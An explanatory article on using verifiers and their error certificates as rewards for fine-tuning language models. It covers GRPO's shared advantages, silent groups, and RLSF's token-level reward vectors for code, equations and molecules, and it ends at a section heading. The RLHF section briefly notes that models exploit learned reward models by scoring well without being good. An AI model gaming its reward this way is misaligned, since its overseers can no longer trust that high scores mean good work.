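# Formal verifiers and error certificates as reward signals for fine-tuning language models

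## How language models are fine-tuned with rewards

A formal verifier is a program that checks a text against fixed rules. For example, a compiler checks whether source code follows the grammar and type rules of its language, and a proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. When a verifier rejects a text, it often returns evidence along with the verdict, such as the line that contains the error or an input on which the code fails. This evidence is called a certificate. Researchers use both verdicts and certificates as rewards for training language models, mainly in programming, mathematics and other fields where a formal check exists. What a certificate can add depends on how the training uses rewards.

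A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of fine-tuning with rewards, describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a good output more likely only by making its tokens more likely, each given the text before it.

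The simplest way to fine-tune a language model is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of every token in those answers. This works, but it requires a written answer for each prompt and doesn't correct the mistakes the model would make on its own. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score outputs. The model samples outputs for a prompt, each output gets a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The process then repeats with the adjusted model.

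### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from people's preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. They first fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Its prediction, one number for the whole output, became the reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Because a reward model is a learned approximation of human judgement, the language model being trained can find outputs that score well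 without being good.

Some tasks need no such approximation, because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training that keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or tested whether a reply obeyed a constraint stated in the prompt. A correct output earned 10 points and any other output earned 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied this idea at a much larger scale. Its rules compared mathematical answers with known ones and checked programs with a compiler and test cases, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Training with these rewards, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,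 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team did not use neural reward models at this stage because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

An RLVR reward is usually an *outcome reward*, a single number for the whole output. For example, a forty-line program receives either a 1 or a 0.

### Advantages, PPO and GRPO

Passing a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts is more worth reinforcing than passing one that it solves nine times in ten. Training algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates what the model usually earns on that prompt. For each token, the algorithm finds the change to the model's parameters that would make the token more probable after the text before it, and multiplies that change by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an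 advantage of greater magnitude causes a larger change.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without biasing it. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so giving every token the same bonus or penalty leaves the average update unchanged. The two algorithms discussed here differ mainly in their choice of baseline.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, before it was used on language models. PPO trains a value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from any point, and computes advantages from those estimates. It also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the probability further in the favoured direction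 does not improve the training objective. For example, if the update favours a token with a probability of 0.01, raising that probability above 0.012 brings no further gain until the next round of sampling. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

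For a language model the value function is expensive. It is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, and it has to estimate the value of every half-finished sentence when the only reward arrives after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, a *group*, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of output *i* is

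Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that output, r is the list of rewards in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. Like most RLHF training, it also adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs for each question and *DeepSeek-R1* drew 16.

### Four attempts at one program

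For example, a prompt might ask for a C++ program that reads a count *n* and then *n* numbers, and prints their sum. The model writes four programs, and the checker compiles each one and runs it on some tests. Program A passes. Program B misspells a variable, program C starts its loop at 1 instead of 0 and misses a number, and program D lacks a semicolon. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for A and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. A's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing program's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, as they always do in GRPO. If two programs had passed, each passing program would have got +1 and each failing program −1. If three had passed,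 each would have got about +0.58 and the failing program about −1.73.

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of outputs. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give +1.5 and −0.5 here. A variant named Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. In standard GRPO, that division cancels the scale of the reward, so giving 10 points for a pass instead of 1 would change nothing.

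GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this from policy gradient theory in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If the only reward comes at the end, the total reward still to come is the same from every position in the output. GRPO subtracts one shared baseline from that total, so the result is also the same for every token. This rule remains standard, and *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (October 2026) describes GRPO in the same way.

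Now look at the body of program B:

```
int n, total = 0; cin >> n;
while (n-- > 0) { int x; cin >> x; total += x; }
cout << totl;
```

The only fault in the program is `totl` on line 3, which should be `total`. The loop on line 2 is correct, but GRPO assigns −0.58 to each of its tokens, the same as to the misspelled name. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematical reasoning, where a solution that goes wrong late has its sound early steps penalised too. GRPO would also reward a clumsy or pointless line in program A with +1.73, as long as the line did no harm.

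Comparison within the group reduces this problem somewhat. If all four programs open with the same first line, that line receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which sums to zero as long as the algorithm gives the four outputs equal weight. Correct text that appears only in failures is still penalized. If only B used a `while` loop, nothing offsets the penalty, and the model becomes a little less likely to write that loop even though it was correct. A correct line should turn up in more successes than failures over time, so the noise should average out, but this takes many samples, and more as outputs get longer.

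This difficulty is called the *credit assignment problem*, the problem of working out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a single final result. Zhang calls GRPO's method of giving every token the same credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs. A simple school maths problem may take about 500 tokens, but *DeepSeek-R1* averages around 23,000 on AIME problems, and a single reward of 0 provides very little information about any one of those tokens. PPO can in principle do better, since its value function estimates the expected reward at each token and the advantage can change along the output. How good those estimates are for language models is debated. Another remedy is a *process reward*, which scores the separate steps of an output. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, but the scores came from another trained network.

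Suppose program A had failed too. All four rewards would then be 0, as would their mean and standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and since each reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the group, although program D failed only because of one semicolon.

Groups in which every output passes or every output fails are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and give the probability of one as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of passing and G is the group size. If the model passes 5% of the time, a group of four is silent about 81% of the time, and a group of eight about 66%. Bay and Yearick then applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for one fixed model,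 Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 59% of groups of four would be silent, as would 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. These figures are a snapshot, since the rates shift as training goes on. They also include all-correct groups, which matter less because the model had little left to fix. All-wrong groups are the greater loss because they occur on the problems the model cannot yet do.

One common response is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both successful and failed attempts. Adding this step to the system's other changes raised its AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change, though the order in which the team added the changes may have affected the size of each gain. The filter keeps the number of useful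 prompts steady, but the model still learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. Larger groups help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems, and if its true chance of solving one of them is zero, no group size will produce a success.

The checker often produces more information than the reward of 0. For program B, a compiler would report an undeclared name on line 3. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) calls the single number an information bottleneck because programming environments commonly return the type of error, the line and the input that triggered it, and standard RLVR discards all of this before the update.

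*RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) proposed Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Feedback, which converts a tool's error certificate into a list of rewards, one for each token. A misspelled variable such as `totl` can then score worse than a loop above it, even when no program in the batch passes. The paper appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

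## What checkers report when they reject an output

Jha and colleagues use "certificate" for any evidence a tool returns with its verdict. In the theory of algorithms, the word refers more narrowly to evidence that takes less work to check than the answer it supports took to find.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the narrow meaning with a small problem, which is to colour each point in a network red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no to whether this is possible, and its user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns evidence, which is the colouring if the answer is yes and a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. Such a loop rules out a colouring because colours have to alternate around it. In a loop of five points, for example, the fifth would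 be the same colour as the first, which is its neighbour. Anyone can confirm that the loop is in the network by tracing it, without understanding how the program found it.

A certificate in this sense must be easy to check, and it must be easy to see why passing the check proves the answer. A complete log of the program's run fails the second condition, because it proves the answer only if the program is correct. McConnell and colleagues don't define these conditions exactly, and they accept that borderline cases are a matter of taste. The practical benefit is that the checker can be much shorter than the program whose output it checks. In LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, the module that tests whether a graph can be drawn on a page without edges crossing has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130.

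Jha and colleagues use "certificate" more loosely. Their examples include proofs that a formula has no solution, but also compiler messages and the results of equivalence tests. A message such as "undeclared name on line 3" comes with no proof, and someone who doubted it would have to read the program or run another compiler. The missing proof hardly matters in training, because compiling is quick and compilers are usually reliable. Training also benefits from knowing where in the output the error is, which the narrow definition doesn't require. An odd loop provides both a proof and a location, since it proves that the graph can't be coloured with two colours and shows which lines in the graph prevent it. Other certificates prove that an output is wrong without locating the error, which most compiler messages do locate.

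### How long a certificate can get

RLSF requires "poly-sized" certificates, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Whether a tool can meet this condition depends on the problem, and the best-studied case is SAT.

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its parts to be true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses:

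1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Without clause 4, the solver could return "x true, y true", and a reader could check this by substitution. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) points out that a satisfying assignment is always a short proof of satisfiability. With all four clauses, no assignment works, and the answer "unsatisfiable" alone gives the reader nothing to inspect, so the solver has to write a proof.

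Here the proof takes two steps. The first adds the clause "x", because if x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true and clause 2 would then fail. The second derives a contradiction, because with x true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 then fails. In LRAT, the proof format that Philipp uses, every step lists the earlier clauses it relies on in the right order, so the checker never has to search. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than solving the formula with the solver CaDiCaL.

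The main track of the annual SAT competition has required proofs since 2016. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that wrong answers there have become rare and that proofs often contain hundreds of millions of steps.

Some proofs have to be long, and the standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which states, falsely, that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. For ten holes it has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses, of which 11 give every pigeon a hole and 550 forbid two pigeons from sharing one. The resolution rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proves that no polynomial in the length of the formula bounds the length of the shortest proof that uses only this rule. The formula grows as the cube of the number of holes, but Buss and Nordström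 give the growth of the proof as exponential, which they explain intuitively by saying that resolution cannot count.

Haken's theorem applies only to resolution, though. Haken noted that the same formulas have proofs of polynomial length in extended resolution, where a proof may introduce new variables as abbreviations. According to Bryant and colleagues, DRAT, a widely used proof format, allows this too. Finding the short proof is a separate difficulty for the solver.

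Probably no format can keep every proof short. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have short, quickly checkable certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, so if its "no" answers also had such certificates, the two classes would be equal, and most complexity theorists doubt that they are. McConnell and colleagues therefore leave a length limit out of their definition, since it would exclude many problems for which certificates have proved useful.

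Jha and colleagues include the limit but concede in a footnote that tools for NP-hard problems cannot always meet it. They add that compilers, algebra systems and solvers work well in practice. That claim is fair for their own experiments, because a compiler's error list or a chemistry toolkit's log is short. The concession matters more for training on a SAT solver's output, because the full proof may be far too long to use.

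### What each tool returns

The compiler g++ reports the misspelled `totl` in program B at line 3, column 9, counting from the first line shown earlier. A type checker, which is part of most compilers, also gives a line and column when code applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying a number by a word.

An SMT solver extends SAT to numbers, functions and other kinds of data. Given x > 3 and x < 10, it might return x = 4. Philipp's example of an unsatisfiable input has three statements: a equals b, a has the property p, and b doesn't have the property p. The certificate has eight steps, and the first three only restate the assumptions.

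Many solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory. Given x > 3, x < 2 and y = 7, the solver can return just the first two. A core is never longer than the input, so it always meets RLSF's condition on size. But it isn't a certificate in the narrow sense, because checking it means solving the problem again with only those constraints. A proof, by contrast, is easy to check but may be enormous.

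Program verifiers use SMT solvers to check a program against a specification, a formal statement of what its output must satisfy. The verifier breaks the task into logical statements called *proof obligations*. For each obligation, it asks the solver for a case in which the obligation fails. Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, accepts a function only if the solver z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every such query. Here is a small method in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier:

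```
method CountTo(n: nat) returns (i: nat)
  ensures i == n
{
  i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
  { i := i + 1; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The `invariant` line is an annotation for the verifier, a fact that must hold before the loop starts and after each pass. When the loop ends, `i` is at least `n`, and by the invariant it is at most `n`, so `i` equals `n`. If the programmer writes `i <= n` as the loop condition by mistake, the loop runs one extra time, and Dafny reports that the loop might not maintain the invariant.

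In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort verification failures into five kinds. A program can fail a postcondition (what must hold at the end), a precondition (what must hold when one method calls another), a safety condition such as staying within an array's bounds, a loop invariant, or termination. The verifier's report gives the location of each failure as well as its kind. A program that doesn't compile never reaches this stage and also produces an empty list of failures, so an empty list alone doesn't show that a program passed.

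In the proof assistant Lean, a proof is usually a series of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic transforms the current goal, which is the statement left to prove. The theorem below states that if q is true, then "p or q" is true.

```
theorem pick (p q : Prop) (h : q) : p ∨ q := by
  left
  exact h
```

The tactic `left` selects the left-hand side to prove, so the goal becomes p. The next line supplies h, a proof of q. Lean reports an error at h, with the message that h proves q where the goal requires p. If the proof had stopped after `left`, Lean would have listed p as an unsolved goal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) explains that Lean records these goals and errors as it works through the tactics, before a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. A tactic without an error is a legal step even when the proof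 as a whole fails.

A computer algebra system manipulates formulas and can test whether two expressions are equal. Jha and colleagues used one, SymPy, for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach 24. If the model writes 8 − 3 = 6, SymPy evaluates the left side to 5, so the equation is false. If an equation has variables, the system can subtract one side from the other and simplify. For (x + 1)² = x² + 1, this leaves 2x rather than 0. Setting x = 1 gives 4 on the left and 2 on the right, and this counterexample is a certificate even in the narrow sense.

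For chemistry, Jha and colleagues used RDKit, a toolkit that reads molecules written in a text notation called SMILES. A digit after an atom opens a ring and the same digit later closes it, so `C1CCCCC1` is a ring of six carbon atoms. If the final digit is missing, RDKit reports an unclosed ring. It also checks each atom's valence, the number of bonds it forms. In `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C`, the first carbon has five bonds but can have only four, so RDKit reports the atom's index and its impossible valence.

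### Where the error appears and where the mistake lies

The position in a report is the place where the tool detected a problem, and the mistake may be somewhere else. A missing brace is the classic example. This version of the summing program lacks the brace that should close the loop after line 4:

```
int main() {
  int n, total = 0; cin >> n;
  while (n-- > 0) {
    int x; cin >> x; total += x;
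  cout << total;
}
```

A parser, the part of a compiler that checks grammar, reads from left to right. Line 5 is legal because a loop may contain a print statement. The brace on line 6 closes the loop instead of the program, so the parser detects the missing brace only at the end of the file, and the compiler reports the error there. Recent versions of g++ add a note that points to the unmatched opening brace on line 1, which is also correct code. Adding a brace where the compiler reports the error makes the program compile, but it then prints a running total on every pass through the loop.

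Type checkers can also report an error away from the mistake that caused it. OCaml programmers rarely write down the types of their variables, so the compiler infers them from how the code uses each name and stops at the first conflict. Pavlinovic, King and Wies (2014), in *Finding Minimum Type Error Sources*, discuss a student's program that defines x as a list of numbers and then calls `print_string x`. The compiler reported the error at x, but the student later confirmed that x was fine and that `print_string` was the wrong function. Both names are on the same line, so a reward assigned by line would have covered the mistake, while one assigned to the exact token reported would have penalised the wrong word. In another student program, the compiler reported line 10 for a mistake on line 7. *A Practical Framework for Type Inference Error Explanation* (2016) also describes error messages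 that highlight code far from the mistake.

Pavlinovic and colleagues measured how often this happens on 20 randomly chosen student programs with type errors. They took the true source of each error to be whatever the student changed to fix it. OCaml's message matched the source exactly in 5 programs, came close in 9 and missed it in 6. The sample is small, and the students' own fixes are an imperfect standard. The sample also leaves out errors such as undeclared names, because their location is seldom in doubt. The misspelled `totl` is such an error, so the position the compiler reports for it is a good guide. The problem should also be less common in C++ than in OCaml, because C++ programmers declare most types explicitly.

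The Lean proof shows that a legal step can be the mistake. Lean reports the error on the line `exact h`, but that line becomes correct if the author replaces `left` with `right`. Using `left` is a valid way to start proving an "or" statement, but here it produced a goal that the author couldn't prove. Locating this mistake requires knowing which goals are still provable, and Lean's error message doesn't include that.

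Program verifiers can also reject correct code. If someone deletes the `invariant` line from `CountTo`, the method still counts to n. But without that line in the proof, Dafny can establish only that i is at least n after the loop, and it reports that the postcondition might not hold. In the benchmark of 500 verified Python programs that Ma and colleagues use, 257 reference proofs contain annotations like this invariant. With the mistaken loop condition `i <= n`, Dafny misleadingly attaches the error to the invariant, which is correct, rather than to the condition one line above it.

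Some reports contain no position at all. Program C from the earlier example might have this loop:

```
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) { int x; cin >> x; total += x; }
```

On the input "1 5", which means one number with the value 5, the program prints 0 instead of 5. This input is a *counterexample*. It proves that the program is wrong but doesn't show which token is wrong, since changing either `i = 1` to `i = 0` or `i < n` to `i <= n` repairs the program. Similarly, the false equation 8 − 3 = 6 doesn't show which number is wrong, since 9 − 3 = 6 and 8 − 2 = 6 are both true. In the Game of 24, the error must be the 6 because the rules of the puzzle fix the player's numbers.

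Omissions are hard to assign to tokens because the missing text has no token. An unclosed ring in `C1CCCCC` could mean that the 1 shouldn't be there, or that another 1 belongs after one of the later atoms. Jha and colleagues had this problem in their chemistry tasks. They could attach an error to a specific atom when the model predicted a reaction's product and included an atom absent from the starting materials. But when the model predicted the starting materials from a product and left out an atom the product contains, they had to penalise the whole output.

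Even when a checker gives the exact position of an error, there can be several possible repairs. RDKit correctly reports that the first atom in `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` has too many bonds. Removing any one of its five neighbours would fix the molecule, as would replacing the atom with phosphorus, which can form five bonds.

### Choosing among possible culprits

Unsatisfiable cores are the clearest example of how the choice of report affects which parts of an output look wrong. Suppose a language model has to write a consistent set of constraints and produces x > 3, x < 2 and x < 1. There are two minimal cores, meaning contradictory sets that become satisfiable if any member is removed: {x > 3, x < 2} and {x > 3, x < 1}. If the solver returns one of these, the constraint it leaves out appears harmless. Which one it returns can depend on details such as the order in which it processes the constraints.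 Solvers don't always minimise their cores, so it might also return all three constraints.

A core also doesn't show how to repair the set. Deleting x < 2 resolves the first conflict and leaves the second. Deleting x > 3 resolves both, but it is the wrong repair if the prompt asked for a number above 3, because the other two constraints are then the mistakes.

Pavlinovic and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem. They translate the typing rules for a program into constraints, give each constraint a weight, and have a solver find the set with the lowest total weight whose removal makes the rest consistent. If the three inequalities each had a weight of 1, this method would remove x > 3, because the other two have a total weight of 2. If x > 3 had a weight of 3 instead, the method would remove the other two, even though the contradiction is the same.

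One example from Pavlinovic and colleagues is the OCaml program `let x = "hi" in not x`, which applies the logical operation `not` to a piece of text. The program yields five constraints, and removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The corresponding repairs include changing the text "hi", replacing `not` with a different function, and even rewriting `not` itself in OCaml's standard library. Type theory provides no basis for choosing among these repairs, so Pavlinovic and colleagues rank them. They rule out changes to libraries and to types that the programmer wrote down, and otherwise prefer changes to smaller expressions.

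These are sensible assumptions about how people make mistakes, and they helped. On the same 20 programs, the first location their tool returned matched the true source in 9 cases, came close in 8 and missed in 3. *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2024) still describes the tool as the state of the art, although no one had maintained it since its publication. But the ranking relies on these assumptions about human programmers, and a language model may make different mistakes.

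A checker's report usually narrows down where an error is without proving that a specific token is wrong. A parser's error means that no valid program begins with the text up to that point, so the mistake is there or earlier. An unsatisfiable core means that at least one of the constraints in it has to change. Picking out a single line or token requires a further rule, such as choosing the first error in reading order or the smallest repair. Two compilers with different rules could accept and reject the same programs but point to different tokens.

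## From an error report to a reward for each token

Jha and colleagues use one procedure for all their tools, and only the marking rule changes from task to task. A round of RLSF training has six steps:

1. The language model receives a prompt and samples a complete output.
2. A symbolic tool, such as a compiler, checks the output and returns a certificate.
3. The training program splits the output into segments at delimiters, such as the line breaks in source code.
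4. It marks each segment as correct or erroneous, using the certificate.
5. It copies each segment's mark to all the tokens in that segment. The resulting list of rewards is the *reward vector*.
6. PPO updates the model with these rewards, and the next round starts with the updated model.

The tool runs outside the neural network as an ordinary program, so an existing compiler or algebra system will do. Jha and colleagues did have to modify TRL, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models, to work with reward vectors. (Other researchers use the abbreviation RLSF for unrelated methods, such as reinforcement learning from self-feedback.)

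The feedback is only as precise as the segments, even though every token has its own entry in the vector. If the segments are lines of code, one wrong character affects the reward of every token on its line.

### The rule for C++ programs

In the programming task, the model turns pseudo-code, an informal description of a program's steps, into C++. The training program compiles the result and, if that works, runs it on a set of tests. Apart from the special tokens that mark the start and end of an output, the rule is:

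- A token on a line with a compiler error gets 0.
- Any other token gets 1 + r, where r is the share of tests the program passed. If the program doesn't compile, r is 0.

Here is another version of the summing program, this time with the misspelling on line 2:

```
int n, total = 0; cin >> n;
while (n-- > 0) { int x; cin >> x; totl += x; }
cout << total;
```

Suppose the three lines have 12, 22 and 6 tokens. The compiler reports an undeclared name on line 2, so the 22 tokens there get 0. The program can't run, so r is 0, and the other 18 tokens get 1 each.

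Now suppose the model spells the name correctly and the program passes 60% of its tests. Then r is 0.6, and every token gets 1.6:

| Line | Tokens | Reward per token with the misspelling | Reward per token with 60% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 22 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 |

The corrected program might fail the other 40% because their sums are too large for an `int`, which on most computers holds values up to about 2.1 billion. The mistake would then be on line 1, which declares `total` as an `int` when it needs a larger type. But line 1 gets the same 1.6 as the other two lines, because the C++ rule locates only compiler errors. Once a program compiles, RLSF gives every token the same reward, so any partial credit is for the whole output.

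The rule also depends on the compiler reporting the line that contains the mistake. If the model omits the declaration of `total` on line 1, the compiler reports an undeclared name on lines 2 and 3, where the program uses `total`. Those two lines get 0 although they are correct, and line 1 is the only line that gets 1.

A reward of 0 doesn't necessarily make a token less likely, because PPO compares rewards with its value function's predictions. Longer programs can also have larger total rewards, since every token adds its own reward.

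### Rules for equations and molecules

For the Game of 24, the marks come from SymPy, which checks each equation. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 × 6 = 24. If the model writes 13 − 9 = 5 instead, the training program can mark that segment as erroneous and leave 10 − 4 = 6 alone.

A true equation can still make 24 unreachable. A player who starts with 13 + 9 = 22 has 22, 4 and 10 left, and no combination of those gives 24. SymPy accepts 13 + 9 = 22, just as Lean accepted the tactic `left` in the earlier proof. The arithmetic check detects false steps but not bad choices, so the model can learn about bad choices only from whether it reaches 24.

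Jha and colleagues trained models on three chemistry tasks. In molecule generation, the model writes a molecule that fits a written description. In forward synthesis, it predicts what a set of starting materials will produce, and in retrosynthesis it works backwards from a product to possible starting materials. Each correct token gets a reward of 1 and each erroneous token gets 0. The token that marks the end of the output gets 1 only if the whole answer is correct.

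RDKit can link some errors to particular tokens. When it reports an atom with too many bonds, the penalty goes to that part of the molecule. In forward synthesis, a product can't contain an element that was missing from the starting materials, so any such atom in the answer is also an error with a known location.

When an output omits something required, every token gets the same penalty. Suppose a description calls for an alcohol, a molecule with an oxygen and hydrogen group attached to a carbon atom, and the model writes `CC`, which is ethane. The molecule is valid but lacks the required group, so every token gets 0. Ethanol, `CCO`, would have met that requirement. The same applies to atoms missing from the answer in retrosynthesis. For these errors, RLSF's reward vector gives no more information about where the error is than an ordinary outcome reward.

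Security flaws in programs can also be hard to locate. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) attributes most of them to structural faults, such as missing checks, which can rarely be traced to one token. Its training method therefore spreads the penalty for a vulnerability over the whole program, while rewarding individual tokens that make code secure.

### What the five experiments found

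Jha and colleagues compared RLSF with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from a yes-or-no reward. On C++ problems, they used CodeGemma-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters, and measured Pass@1, the percentage of problems on which a single attempt passes all tests. For the Game of 24, they used Meta's Llama2-7b and counted the puzzles it solved.

| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Yes-or-no reward | RLSF |
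|---|---|---|---|
| C++ from pseudo-code, CodeGemma-2b | 9.0% | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Game of 24, Llama2-7b | 1% | 1% | 26% |

RLSF also outperformed the traditional methods on all three chemistry tasks. Those results are harder to attribute to token-level feedback, because part of the chemistry reward applies to the whole molecule.

The paper also emphasises that small models trained with RLSF outperformed two much larger closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, since both GPT models are several generations old. They were also uneven, because Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the small models for the task but only prompted the GPT models. The results show that a specialised small model could beat a general large one, but they provide little evidence about the value of a reward vector.

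### Why the C++ comparison can't isolate token-level feedback

Comparing RLSF with the yes-or-no reward is more informative, because both use reinforcement learning on the same model. Pass@1 was 12.8% with the yes-or-no reward and 28.8% with RLSF, though finer feedback may not account for all of the 16-percentage-point difference.

But the two rewards also contain different information. The yes-or-no reward in the C++ experiment depends only on whether the program compiles. RLSF's reward includes the share of tests passed, and Pass@1 also measures passing tests. The baseline's reward therefore did not directly reward working programs, since a program that compiled but always printed the wrong answer would earn the full reward.

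In an earlier experiment, *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called PPOCoder on code completion. The researchers removed the last 25 tokens from Python functions and trained a model to restore them. No tests were available, so the checker's part of the reward was +1 if the code compiled and −1 if it didn't. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share that exactly matched the original only rose from 42.61% to 42.63%. A completion that differs from the original can also be right, and PPOCoder's reward also included similarity to the original code. Even so, the model became much better at producing code that compiles without becoming noticeably better at recovering the intended code.

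Two more training runs would have helped separate the explanations for the C++ result. One would give the whole program a single reward that reflects both compilation and the share of tests passed. The other would keep the penalty on erroneous lines but leave r at 0 throughout. The test results would explain most of the improvement if the first run came close to 28.8%, and the location of the errors would explain most of it if the second did. Without these runs, the experiment shows only that RLSF's reward as a whole beat a much less informative one.

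The Game of 24 result has a related problem. SymPy's check identifies which equations are false, but a single yes-or-no reward for the whole attempt omits that information. A fairer baseline would give the whole attempt one reward based on the proportion of true equations, which would reflect how many were false but not which ones. The yes-or-no reward might also have failed because successes were too rare. If it required a full solution, a model that solves 1% of puzzles would produce about 99 failures for every success and have very little to learn from. RLSF still gave credit for correct arithmetic in failed attempts. This is an advantage of a richer reward, but partial credit for the whole output might have provided much of it.

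### Compiler and test feedback before RLSF

Researchers had trained language models on compiler and test results for some years, and their experiments provide further evidence about where to place the reward. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each. Every Python program that the model wrote got one of four rewards:

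| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 |
| Fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes all tests | +1 |

CodeRL's baseline was the reward for the program the model wrote by always choosing its most probable next token. A second neural network, the *critic*, learned to predict a program's outcome from its text. During training, the critic's estimate at each token set how strongly the outcome affected that token. CodeRL therefore had token-level feedback in 2022, but it came from a learned guess about which tokens mattered rather than from the compiler's line numbers.

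Le and colleagues then kept the outcome reward and changed how they distributed it across tokens. Pass@1 was 1.62% with equal weight on all tokens, 1.64% with a fixed rule that reduced the weight from the start of the program to the end, and 2.20% with the critic's weights. How the reward was distributed seems to have mattered here, although the critic's weights also changed the overall size of the update. The model had scored 2.00% before this stage, so reinforcement learning with the critic's weights raised its score by 0.20 percentage points, while the other two schemes lowered it.

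PPOCoder technically gives every token a reward, but the checker contributes only to the last token's reward. The rewards for earlier tokens contain only a penalty for drifting from the original model. When tests are available, PPOCoder uses the same four rewards as CodeRL and adds scores for how closely the program's structure and data flow match a reference solution. Shojaee and colleagues measured a Pass@1 of 1.74% on APPS for PPOCoder, against 1.71% for CodeRL.

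### RLTF had already penalised the reported line

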